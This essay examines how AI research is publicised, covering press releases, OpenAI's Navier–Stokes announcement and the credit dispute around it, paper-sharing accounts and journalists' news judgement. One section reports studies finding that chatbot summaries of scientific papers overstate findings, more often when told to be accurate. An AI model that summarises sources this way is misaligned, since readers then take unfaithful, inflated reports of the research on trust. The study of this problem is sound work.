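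Rachit Dubey, one of the paper's five authors, replied that the press was "really misrepresenting our study" by reporting that ten minutes of AI use erodes people's thinking. He said the authors had never advocated such language and were not at fault for it. Bergstrom "vehemently" disagreed. He accepted that a newspaper may not let scientists check a story about their work, but said that a university press office does let them check its release, and that doing so is as much a duty as writing honestly. Cutts, a science journalist, agrees with Bergstrom on this point. She describes university releases as advertisements written to attract the media, and says researchers have considerable control over them.

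The paper weakens Dubey's defence. In the abstract of its April version, the effects emerge after "∼10 minutes". A statement for general readers describes a "heavy cognitive cost" after "just" that long, and the introduction suggests that AI assistance "erodes precisely these capacities", meaning the abilities to regulate effort and persist through difficulty. The team's project page repeats the line about the heavy cost. By Sumner's method, which takes the paper as the baseline, the Berkeley headline would hardly count as exaggerated. It does, however, make a firm statement where the authors wrote "suggest", and it applies a result about the study's participants to the reader.

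Reporters had been using similar language for months before Berkeley published anything. Cramer (2026) headlined a story on 11 May *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, although the experiments did not measure the brain. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* described AI as eroding readers' motivation. The Decoder conveyed more of the finding by specifying the use of AI "as an answer machine". Dubey contributed to the alarm too. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* quotes him warning that rapid use of AI in education could produce a "generation of learners and people who will not know what they're capable of". Engadget added that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed.

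Dubey has a fair point that the paper's limitations section is careful and that no author can control every headline. But the "10 minutes" figure came from the abstract. The authors could have prevented much of the trouble by stating the experiment's limits there too, and the press office could have done so by reading the whole paper.

### Companies that publish their own news

University press offices usually write about a paper that other people can read. Companies often publish the announcement before the paper, and sometimes there is no paper. The newsletter Normal Tech called a Google blog post about AI agents that had built an operating system "effectively a press release". It praised Google for giving the exact cost, $916.92, and the amount of text the agents had processed, because many such announcements omit the cost. But Google did not release the source code or the agents' logs,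 so outsiders could not check how good the system was or whether the agents had copied existing code.

Reporters may not notice what is missing. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study of British media, led by J. Scott Brennen, tied most AI articles to industry and found that they tended to present AI as a set of technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". Nielsen recounts that a Canadian team likewise found that established news outlets covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics.

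A larger review, by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, covers 30 published studies of AI in the news. Most of those studies found that coverage had grown strongly, was largely positive about AI and treated it mainly as an economic subject. Weili Wang and colleagues compared coverage in Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022 and found that national priorities also matter. Most of this research predates the boom in chatbots. Early work on British headlines since then found that they alternated between promises to solve social problems and warnings of imminent danger. This coverage is less positive but not necessarily more independent, since AI companies make both kinds of statement.

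### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes equations

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced on its own website that one of its unreleased models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The post, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, gave reporters an unusually good test of a company announcement.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and they are used to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing it at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

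OpenAI's system proved that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, and the speed at its centre grows without limit even though the total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the breakdown come from the fluid's own motion rather than from an infinite push. The institute's official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. The proof establishes the two in which the equations can break down. Both allow an outside force, so the proof does not show whether a singularity can form without one.

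The company also published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about, but they don't need to trust the company or a model about the reasoning. Referees might take many months to check a conventional proof of this importance.

OpenAI's account of how it found the proof is much harder to check. It says that it heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set its agents (copies of the model that use tools and exchange messages) to work on all those still open. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Staff gave different groups different versions of the question,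 passed the best ideas between groups, and switched to a better-trained model partway through. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, produced the proof on 5 September, after 88 hours. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

The evening before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had published his own account. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had used AI models from both companies to find a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force, a step towards Navier–Stokes. According to Wright (2026), in *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*, Buckmaster thought the approach Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described to him on a call sounded suspiciously familiar. He asked whether the company's model had trained on the pair's work and, he says, got no answer. He also says OpenAI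 offered him a share of the credit on terms that excluded Alpöge, and he refused.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first on the Euler problem with an outside force. It also says it "cannot rule out" that data from their use of its products, with their identities removed, helped improve its models. Scientific American reported that OpenAI solved its version of the Euler problem by a different method, but that its full proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Wright puts the call on a Friday, while OpenAI says it contacted the pair after it had finished checking the proof, on Sunday 6 September.

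News outlets covered the dispute immediately. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treated it as a question of whether researchers can trust AI companies with unpublished work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* led with the result and mentioned the controversy directly below. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, worried in a post quoted by Wright that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour alone could set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first.

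A small error shows why details in a company post need checking even when the main result is solid. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the agents on 28 August and solved the problem within 88 hours. According to OpenAI's post, training of the model began on 28 August. On Semafor's dates, the agents would have finished by about 1 September, the day OpenAI says it heard the rumour, which would have badly misled a reader trying to judge the credit dispute.

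### Hype about results that are true

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, saw the September announcements as part of a marketing campaign. In an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) list company claims about hacking and mathematics and object that the media reported them breathlessly, repeating language that made software sound like an emerging general intelligence. They write that when experts looked into the cases, the hacking incidents turned out to be security failures and the mathematics was less new than it had seemed. They also think that talk of "runaway" models lets companies shift responsibility for their own decisions onto a product.

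The critics are right about the incentives. OpenAI does not need the $1 million and does not intend to claim it, but in its post it told potential customers that a model "significantly more capable" than its best public one was on the way. The critics' complaint about novelty also has some merit, since the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to one that two mathematicians had already been developing. But the theorem was new, mathematicians had wanted an answer for about 90 years, and the proof has passed a check that does not depend on anybody's reputation. The coverage by Axios, Quanta Magazine and Wright was not uncritical either.

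OpenAI's earlier record explains some of the suspicion. In October 2025 it announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of those problems, checked the claim and found it was wrong. The design company ZURB contrasts that episode in its newsletter with August 2026, when OpenAI's Astra model produced new proofs in Lean and Bloom called them "big news". Reporters didn't need advanced mathematics to treat the two announcements differently, because in August OpenAI published proofs that other people could check by computer. Lean cannot check other claims in a company's post, such as how much the staff helped or what data the model had learned from. For those, a reporter still needs documents or people from outside the company.

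## Social media accounts, trending lists and AI summaries

Most AI papers have no press release or company post. Many researchers hear of new papers from social media accounts whose owners go through arXiv's daily lists and share a selection, and reporters can follow the same accounts.

### Who makes the selection

Two of the best-known accounts of this kind on X belong to Ahsen Khaliq, who posts as AK, and Aran Komatsuzaki. A typical post gives a paper's title, a line or two from the abstract, a picture and a link. Both accounts select papers without ranking them, and X then shows more followers the posts that people reply to and repost.

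Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, runs a page of daily papers. Khaliq, who works there, started it in 2023 as a list of personal picks. Users can now submit papers, and their votes determine the ranking. Digg, which became popular in the 2000s by letting readers vote links up its front page, now ranks AI papers alongside other AI news, such as product launches and lawsuits.

Votes and reposts measure interest. People can vote for a paper after reading only its title, and few could check a long set of experiments in the day or so that a paper spends near the top of a trending list. Early votes probably matter more than late ones, because a paper high on the list gets more readers and therefore more votes.

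### Papers that two accounts shared

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Tweets to Citations*, tried to measure how a post from AK or Komatsuzaki affects a paper. They collected every paper the two accounts had linked to between December 2018 and October 2023. AK had shared 9,171, about five a day, and Komatsuzaki 1,273. Full records existed for more than 8,000 of these papers.

The two accounts may pick papers that would do well anyway, so the researchers tried to match each shared paper with a similar one that neither account had posted. Both papers had to come from the same conference or journal in the same year and be equally free to read. They also had to be in the same broad range for number of authors and for how often other researchers had cited the first author and the most prominent author. Among the papers that met these conditions, a program chose the one with the most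 similar title and abstract. The researchers found matches for about three quarters of the shared papers.

Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the papers matched to them. For papers Komatsuzaki shared, the medians were 31 and 12. The abstract describes this as two to three times as many citations, which overstates the ratio for AK, about 1.7.

The twins might still have been worse than the papers they were matched with. To check, the researchers compared reviewers' scores from conferences that publish them. Both papers had scores in only 939 of 7,222 pairs (13%), and those scores did not differ significantly. That is reassuring, but most pairs could not be checked, and reviewers may miss the qualities that later make a paper popular.

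The researchers then estimated how much of the gap the posts had caused. They called a paper highly cited if it was in the top half, the top quarter or the top tenth for citations. Shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than their twins to reach the top half, 16 points more likely to reach the top quarter and 9 points more likely to reach the top tenth. To remove the part that came from better papers, they subtracted the same kind of gap in review scores:

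effect = (C₁ − R₁) − (C₀ − R₀)

C is the share of papers with many citations, R is the share with high review scores, and the subscripts mark shared papers (1) and twins (0). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of shared papers and 41% of twins had many citations, while 52% and 48% had high scores. The raw citation gap is 19 points and the score gap is 4, so the estimated effect is 15 points. In the real data, the corrected effects were smaller than the raw ones but clearly above zero at every cut-off, and were smallest for the most cited papers.

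The estimate depends on five assumptions. Three are fairly harmless: either account might have picked or passed over any of the papers, the recorded citations reflect what happened to each paper, and no influence lies outside the measured and hidden factors in the model. The fourth is that a post does not affect review scores. It may, since many reviewers look up the papers they are judging, and the method would then subtract some of the real effect and give too low a figure.

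The fifth assumption is the weakest. It requires hidden qualities to raise citations and review scores by the same amount. But a paper that comes with useful free software might gain hundreds of citations without impressing reviewers more than the paper it was matched with. If AK likes to share such papers, the estimated effect of a post includes citations that the software brought in. The researchers also lacked reliable data on where authors worked, so they could not match papers by institution. They acknowledge that only a randomised trial could settle the question.

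They also found that both accounts mostly shared papers with American affiliations, even as China's share of AI papers grew. Missing and self-reported affiliations make this finding uncertain. The published version, *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024), appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It supports the accounts' role as curators but advises researchers not to depend on only a few of them.

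### Posts assigned at random

Peoples, Midway and colleagues (2016), in *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research*, found that among 1,599 ecology papers, as in AI, those with more tweets tended to have more citations. Researchers outside AI have since run trials to test whether the tweets were the cause.

*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 11 life scientists, with an average of about 15,000 followers each, covered one journal each in their field. Every month for ten months, a random number generator picked five new articles from each journal. The scientist tweeted about one of them in the usual way, with a short summary, a picture and a link, and did not tweet about the other four. This produced 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

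In the five journals with download figures, people downloaded tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as control papers on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the tweeted papers had an 81% higher Altmetric score and about twice as many tweets. But they had only slightly more citations (8.6 against 8.0 in one database and 13.4 against 12.0 in another), and either difference could easily be due to chance.

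Branch and colleagues cannot rule out a small benefit. They calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect a gain of 12%, and 770 to detect one of 7%. With four controls for each tweeted paper, a study of 770 would include almost 4,000 articles, the figure given in Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research 'fail to boost citations'* (2024).

Two smaller trials in medicine also found no gain in citations. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, a journal promoted 89 of 177 articles on social media. After two years, those articles had slightly fewer citations than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. They did not get more downloads either. In *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a trial with 162 articles, promotion raised the median Altmetric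 score from 1 to 4, but the median number of citations was 1 in both groups.

The AI study may have found a much larger gain for several reasons. AK and Komatsuzaki chose their papers, while the life scientists did not, and someone with a good eye will pick papers that later do well whether or not the posts help. A gain as large as AK's would very probably have shown up even with 110 papers, so either much of the AI gap comes from good choices, or posts work differently in AI, or both.

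The AI accounts may well work differently from those in the experiment. Each experimental tweet got about 3,000 views and sent only 18 people to the paper, and about half the followers of accounts that size are members of the public, who seldom write papers. Melissa Márquez, one of the 11 life scientists, told Times Higher Education that scientists seem to use social media more to distribute findings than to discover them in their own specialty. AI researchers are more active on X, AK and Komatsuzaki have many more followers, and the large number of preprints gives people a stronger reason to rely on someone else's selection. A trial in which AK posted papers from a random list would show how much of the gap remains.

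A newspaper strike provides better evidence that publicity itself can bring citations. David Phillips and colleagues, in *Importance of the Lay Press in the Transmission of Medical Knowledge to the Scientific Community* (1991), studied *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the *New York Times* had covered in the late 1970s. In their first year, these articles received about 73% more citations than similar articles the newspaper had not covered. The reporters may have chosen articles that would have been cited more anyway. But during a strike of about three months in 1978, *Times* staff kept preparing an edition for the record that did not reach readers. The journal articles they chose for it gained no extra citations.

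During the strike, reporters still chose which papers to cover, but readers did not see the coverage, so the strike separates the two explanations unusually well. However, the sample was small, and doctors in 1978 had far fewer ways to hear about new research than AI researchers have now.

None of this work measured whether a popular post leads to a news story. Altmetric scores count news coverage, but most of the score increase in the Branch trial came from tweets.

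### Ten Erdős problems

A short post can be misunderstood even when the research behind it is sound, as with OpenAI's mistaken claim about ten Erdős problems in October 2025. Thomas Bloom's database marks each Erdős problem as solved or open.

Two mathematicians, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, had used thousands of queries to GPT-5 to search the literature on the problems that Bloom listed as open. The model located published solutions to ten of them and partial progress on eleven others. Sellke posted that they had "found solutions" to ten problems listed as open. This was true, but the post did not make clear whether the solutions were new proofs or already published.

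Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice president in charge of its science work, repeated the news in stronger terms, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck presented the ten solutions as a sign that AI had begun to accelerate science. About a week earlier, Bubeck had described one such case accurately, explaining that the model had noticed that a problem had been solved 20 years before.

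Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the episode was "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post within a day or so. Bubeck also deleted his and apologised. He said that only solutions in the literature had been found, but he still thought this was valuable because searching old mathematics is hard.

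Bubeck was right about that. The person who knows the list best had missed some of these solutions, and a tool that finds them can save mathematicians from working on solved problems. The correction came quickly partly because one person could check the claim against a public list, and partly because rivals enjoyed repeating it. Most posts about AI papers have no one who can check them so easily. People who remember only the embarrassment may also have the wrong idea now, since OpenAI's proofs of August 2026 were new.

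### The "cognitive virus"

Posts about AI papers often name a famous university or company first, then use a dramatic verb, then state the finding in its strongest form. One company founder, for example, wrote that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models do not reason. Such posts credit an institution with the work of a few of its staff and make a tentative result sound final.

Crediting a single institution is particularly misleading for some papers. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from 3 September, has nine authors. Ricard Solé, who led the work, is at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and Giulio Ruffini works at a research foundation and a company in the same city. The last author, Michael Levin, is at Tufts University and also has a post at Harvard's Wyss Institute, according to Diario de Cultura's *Científicos alertan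 que la IA puede actuar como un "virus cognitivo"* (2026). Crediting the paper to Harvard would mean relying on one affiliation of one author.

"Proved" or "discovered" would be no more accurate, because the team did not test anybody. They adapted the equations that epidemiologists use for infections and applied them to three groups: people who use language models little or not at all, people who use them but can still manage without them, and people who have become dependent on them. In these equations, people start using the models because others around them do. Some users later stop and some become dependent, and dependent people can recover through training or rules that require them to check their own work.

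The model also assumes that thinking for oneself is easier when most other people do it, because schools and employers then expect it. As more people rely on AI, that support weakens and the rest find it harder to think for themselves. Primary's *Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (2026) explains that if this mutual support is strong enough compared with the rate at which people give up the technology, the equations have two stable outcomes, a mostly independent society and a heavily dependent one. Either could occur with the same chatbots, and a small push at the wrong moment could move a society from one to the other.

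The tipping point therefore follows largely from the assumption about mutual support. The assumption is reasonable, but the equations cannot show how strong the support is in real life, or whether any country is near the threshold. Solé told Primary that dependence in this sense begins only when taking the tool away reveals that the person has lost an ability. He was cautious about applying this idea to work that always involves tools, such as programming and translation, and called the three groups "coarse-grained states, not clinical labels".

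The paper's title suggests a much simpler reading, and news stories followed within a week. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Say LLMs Appear to Be Acting as a Cognitive Virus*, a story for Futurism, writes that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed and that it proposes a theoretical framework, but the line under the headline reads "They're infecting us — and actively making us dumber." The Chinese technology site IT之家 published its version, *新研究将大语言模型视为"认知病毒"，持续动脑方可"抵御感染"* (2026), the next day and credited Futurism. The hardware site HotHardware headlined its story *Are LLMs Rotting Your Brain?*, but in the text Killian (2026) writes that the paper is not an experimental study and that its argument is less about brain rot than about how habits spread.

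Diario de Cultura reported the authors' caveat that comparing AI to a virus does not make it a parasite, since some biological viruses benefit their hosts. But the authors chose the phrase "cognitive virus", and their abstract warns of "runaway dynamics" and "abrupt losses in cognitive competence", so reporters were unlikely to lead with the equations.

### Summaries written by chatbots

Hugging Face's page for the paper has a one-sentence summary, probably written by software, above the abstract. According to the summary, the adoption of language models "can spread like a virus through populations" and may bring dependence that threatens people's autonomy unless transmission falls. The abstract proposes that the spread "can be understood through a viral analogy" and describes what happens in a mathematical model. The summary keeps the analogy but does not mention the model, so one of the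 model's possible results reads like a forecast.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how often chatbots make this kind of change. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models and looked for three ways a summary can claim more than its source. A summary might leave out the numbers, so that a result about some of the children in a study becomes a statement about children in general. It might change the past tense to the present, so that a drug that "reduced" pain in a trial "reduces" it. Or it might turn a result into advice.

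Such statements are not always wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source but did not judge whether the source's own claims were justified, so a faithful summary of an exaggerated abstract would pass. Their past-to-present rule is also strict, because many careful writers describe findings in the present tense.

The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one broad claim of this kind, for 100 abstracts from medical journals. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had such a claim. The "simple" prompt only asked for a summary, and the "accuracy" prompt also told the model to avoid inaccuracies. A dash means the researchers have no result for that combination.

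| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse in every model that received both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user who asks for accuracy might therefore get a more sweeping summary than one who does not. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, helped. At the lowest setting, the odds of a broad claim fell by 76%, but people who use a chatbot through its website usually cannot change the temperature.

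The researchers also compared chatbots' summaries of 100 full medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in the experts', ranging from about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 times as high for DeepSeek. These are ratios of odds, as in the press release studies, so they make the gap look larger than plain percentages would.

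Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the results in their table are more mixed than that. LLaMA 3.3 did much worse than LLaMA 2, and Claude did worse with each version. But ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the earlier ChatGPT-4o, and the newest Claude tested still did better than most of its rivals.

They tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and the companies have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages describe chatbots that most people no longer use. Current models may do better or worse. Anyone who reads papers through a chatbot can easily repeat the check by comparing the summary's main claim with the abstract and seeing whether the summary leaves out the number of participants, changes the tense or adds advice that the paper doesn't give.

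## What reporters treat as newsworthy

Reporters hear of far more papers than they can write about, so they reject most of them. David Manning White's 1950 study of gatekeeping examined how one newspaper editor, known as "Mr. Gates", accepted or rejected stories from the wire. Reporters who cover AI make the same kind of choice, but from papers that no news agency has sorted first.

### Where leads come from

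For *Understanding Practices around Computational News Discovery Tools* (2023), Nishal, Sinchai and Diakopoulos interviewed 11 science and technology journalists as they tried a tool that ranked computer science papers from arXiv. The journalists often relied on press releases, but also looked through preprint servers, newsletters, Google alerts, blogs and less prestigious journals. One received about fifty press releases a day and judged them mainly by their titles, which could be misleading. Another complained that preprint sites have few filters, so the only way to find stories was to scroll through the papers and guess which would be popular.

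One interviewee said a *Nature* paper about reviving the organs of dead pigs would probably not have had as much coverage without a press conference. Another said newsworthy research also appears in small society journals that have no press office to announce it.

Reporters who specialise in AI can read the papers themselves. Karen Hao, then at *MIT Technology Review*, told Sivadas and Argoub (2021), in *How to report effectively on artificial intelligence*, that she read five to ten arXiv papers a week in her first months on the subject to learn the terms and ideas that experts kept using. Reading at that rate is a good way to learn the field, but nobody could keep up with it that way now. Computer science submissions to arXiv were 36.5% higher in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026).

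Most other leads come to the reporter. In *How to pitch your startup to an AI journalist* (2022), the editor of Neural, the AI section of the technology site TNW, wrote of receiving 25 to 50 pitches a day, most from start-ups and most bad. Researchers learn to pitch too. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 sci comm course slides* (2025), for a course at a large AI conference, advise them to tell a story rather than just state results, have a hook and an image, get to know the journalist before pitching, and avoid acronyms, which AI researchers increasingly use in their titles.

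Reporters also consider what other people find interesting. Some interviewees who wrote for general news outlets wanted to know how much attention a paper had received on social media, whether an author was local, and whether a prestigious company had taken part. Health journalists in a 2009 study often looked at other news outlets when judging whether a paper was newsworthy.

### How a reporter decides

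An editor can make the first decision about a pitch in seconds. The TNW editor says the attention a pitch gets depends mostly on its subject line and first sentence or two. Once or twice a day, the editor gives up halfway through a pitch, for example because it has not explained what the company does after 350 words. The editor also has little interest in funding announcements, which suit other outlets, or in jokes about AI taking over, which a specialist has heard many times.

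In TechTalks' *How to (not) write an AI pitch* (2021), a reporter who covers research papers suggests starting the subject line with "Research:" and the key point. If a conference or journal has accepted the paper, the reporter suggests naming it as a sign that experts have confirmed the work. Acceptance is not essential, and the reporter has covered several papers that appeared only on arXiv. But a preference for accepted papers puts a new preprint at a disadvantage, because a conference's decision may be months away.

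How old a paper can be depends on the outlet. One of Nishal and colleagues' interviewees said that in a general newsroom, a paper from a few days ago is "already old news". Another, who also wrote for science magazines, would go back two years for an important finding. Some journalists need a story fast. One described having an hour until an editorial meeting and nothing to propose. Freelancers may spend many hours on a pitch before anyone agrees to pay them, so they prefer a subject they can offer to several outlets from slightly different angles. Several interviewees would drop a strong paper that did not suit the outlet.

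*From Crowd Ratings to Predictive Models of Newsworthiness to Support Science Journalism* (Nishal and Diakopoulos, 2022) has the most detailed record of how reporters judge newsworthiness. Two experienced science journalists read the titles and abstracts of 55 computer science papers posted on arXiv in November 2020, rated from 1 to 5 how interesting each would be to report on, and explained why.

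The journalists marked down a paper by Alibaba researchers for being "too incremental" and one on using virtual reality to teach anatomy because the idea was not unique. They thought a new interface for exploring cities would be more interesting if somebody built and deployed it, and that it would be hard to get readers excited about a method for translating languages with little data.

The reporters liked papers that were easy to explain or picture. One praised a paper about an AI that learns from its own errors, because people do that too. A journalist liked another result because they imagined using it to interpret alien languages. One found a system for detecting and tracking people "rather dystopian" but thought it could still make a story. A dull paper could also prompt an article on a related subject. For example, a technical survey of how apps recommend places to visit might lead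 to a story about how much algorithms know about our lives.

Nishal and Diakopoulos sorted these reasons into ten themes, none of which is whether the evidence supports the claim. This is partly because the journalists were judging abstracts, and reporters normally check a finding after choosing it. Hao and Maneesh Agrawala of Stanford University recommended asking how many experiments the researchers ran, what data they used and how often the system fails. Hao also calls other researchers, explains the paper back to them in her own words and lets them correct her. But in a 2016 Harvard survey of 99 journalists who covered medical science, 42 said they lacked time for background research, and 32 had difficulty telling whether a claim was valid.

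### What scepticism about AI changes

*Breaking through the noise*, a master's project at the University of Missouri, reports interviews with ten technology journalists who had covered AI for major publications. They judged AI stories by the same criteria as other stories, and named relevance, impact, novelty and timeliness. A team that instructed a language model to find leads about AI in journalism settled on similar criteria: timeliness, impact, controversy and appeal to a general audience (*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, 2025).

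The Missouri project also found that scepticism about AI, among journalists and the public, influences which AI stories get covered. It attributes this scepticism to worry about jobs, distrust of AI-generated text and images, and the difficulty of the subject. The first two concern what AI does to people, not whether a paper's experiments are sound. A reporter with those doubts may turn down a cheerful pitch about a new product and still accept an alarming paper too readily, because a story about lost jobs is relevant and has a large impact.

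The project aimed to help university press officers promote "positive AI research", and it advises them to stress benefits to society and practical uses. This is sensible advice for getting attention, but many AI papers report a narrow technical result, and a press officer can make such a paper sound useful only by describing applications that the researchers have not tested. The ten interviews show what journalists say they do, which may differ from what they accept on a busy day.

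Others who know the field doubt that reporters are sceptical enough. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher quoted in Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*, said reporters tend to "just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said". In the Reuters Institute's *Methodologies for tracking and reporting AI* (2024), the reporter Hilke Schellmann warned journalists against getting caught up in hype or doom. These views are compatible with the Missouri findings, since a reporter can distrust AI and still repeat a paper's claims without checking them.

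### Predicting coverage from the paper

Interviews cannot show how much each criterion counts, so several teams have trained programs to predict which papers get covered. *Predicting News Coverage of Scientific Articles* (MacLaughlin, Wihbey and Smith, 2018), one of the largest of these studies, used all 91,997 papers published in 2016 that were mentioned that year on at least one news site tracked by the company Altmetric. Many of those sites only copy press releases or abstracts. After the researchers removed 146 such sites, 34,329 of the papers had no coverage on the remaining sites.

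Their program learned from the first 39 weeks of the year and then ranked the papers from the remaining weeks by predicted coverage. The table shows how well it ranked each day's papers when given different information. A score of 1 means the top ten papers were the right ones in the right order, and mistakes near the top lower the score the most.

| What the program knew about each paper | Score |
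|---|---|
| Journal, publisher and subject | 0.41 |
| The same, plus whether it had a press release | 0.55 |
| The same, plus the words of the title | 0.61 |
| All of these, plus the words of the abstract and press release | 0.64 |

A press release on EurekAlert! or the similar site Science Daily was the most useful single feature for predicting news coverage. Subject also mattered a great deal. Papers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* averaged 21.2 news stories each, while papers in general computer science averaged 0.5, one of the lowest figures. Nearly all the papers came from journals, so the computer science figure leaves out most AI research.

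MacLaughlin and colleagues also ran a stricter test. Where possible, they paired each paper that got no news coverage with a covered one from the same journal, on the same subjects and published within a week of it. Either both papers had a press release or neither did. A program that used the text scored 0.60 on these 8,436 pairs, where random guessing scores about 0.5. It scored 0.58 when both papers had a press release. Words such as "fat" and "screening" made coverage more likely, and "protein" and "genes" made it less likely. So the subject, the journal and the press release predict coverage fairly well, but it is hard to predict from the wording which of two similar papers will be covered.

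The data also led the program to learn, wrongly, that papers mentioning Alzheimer's disease get little coverage. Altmetric counted Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's researchers, as news. Thousands of papers that no reporter wrote about entered the data only because Alzforum had listed them. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by an unrepresentative sample. The data left out papers that no tracked site mentioned, so the study cannot show what share of all papers get covered. An older study, cited by Nishal and Diakopoulos, found that of 508,795 papers published in 1990, 66 appeared in *Time* or on NBC News.

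Nishal and Diakopoulos looked at arXiv papers, which seldom have press releases. They had two journalists and three members of the public, paid through an online labour marketplace, rate each of 55 abstracts for relevance to current issues, surprise, size of impact, whether the impact was good or bad, controversy and ease of understanding. The journalists' average rating was above the midpoint for 15 papers, and the public's combined rating was above it for 33.

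The researchers measured agreement with a correlation, which is 1 when two people put the papers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between the two journalists was only 0.30, so they often disagreed about which papers were newsworthy. The correlation between the public's ratings and the journalists' average was 0.38. Surprise was the only criterion on which the public's ratings had no clear relation to the journalists'. This is probably because people outside a field cannot tell which results are new, so a paper that surprises them may be familiar to a specialist reporter, or the other way round.

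The team then trained a program on the public's ratings of 500 other papers. Eight of the ten papers it ranked highest were among the journalists' 15, compared with about three expected by chance. The result is impressive for such a simple program, but it rests on two people's opinions of 55 abstracts, and nobody wrote a story about any of them as part of the study.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCIIMPACT*, tested whether language models can tell which of two papers in the same field received more media mentions. The models saw only the titles and abstracts. Both papers had at least five mentions, and one had at least twice as many as the other. The 11 models they tested were right between 50% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a small model they trained on similar examples reached 72%. The small model picked the award-winning paper from a pair 84% of the time.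 They suggest that media attention is harder to predict because it depends on things outside the text, such as a subject's relevance to society at the time.

Their test counts news stories and social media posts together, so a paper could win because it was popular on X. The models may also recognise famous papers from their training data instead of predicting which ones would get attention. The test leaves out papers with fewer than five mentions, so it doesn't measure whether models can identify which papers will get noticed at all, which matters more to most authors. Newer models might do better, but the test would still have these problems.

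Siravuri and Alhoori (2017), in *What Makes a Research Article Newsworthy?*, used counts of mentions on Twitter, Facebook, blogs and other sites to predict whether a paper had any news coverage. They reported an accuracy of 92%, which is much less impressive than it sounds. They describe a sample of 100,000 papers, half of them with news coverage. But their program found 66% of the covered papers, and 80% of the papers it marked as covered really were. Those figures fit an accuracy of 92% only if about 15% of the papers tested had coverage. If so, a program that always answered "no coverage" would be right about 85% of the time.

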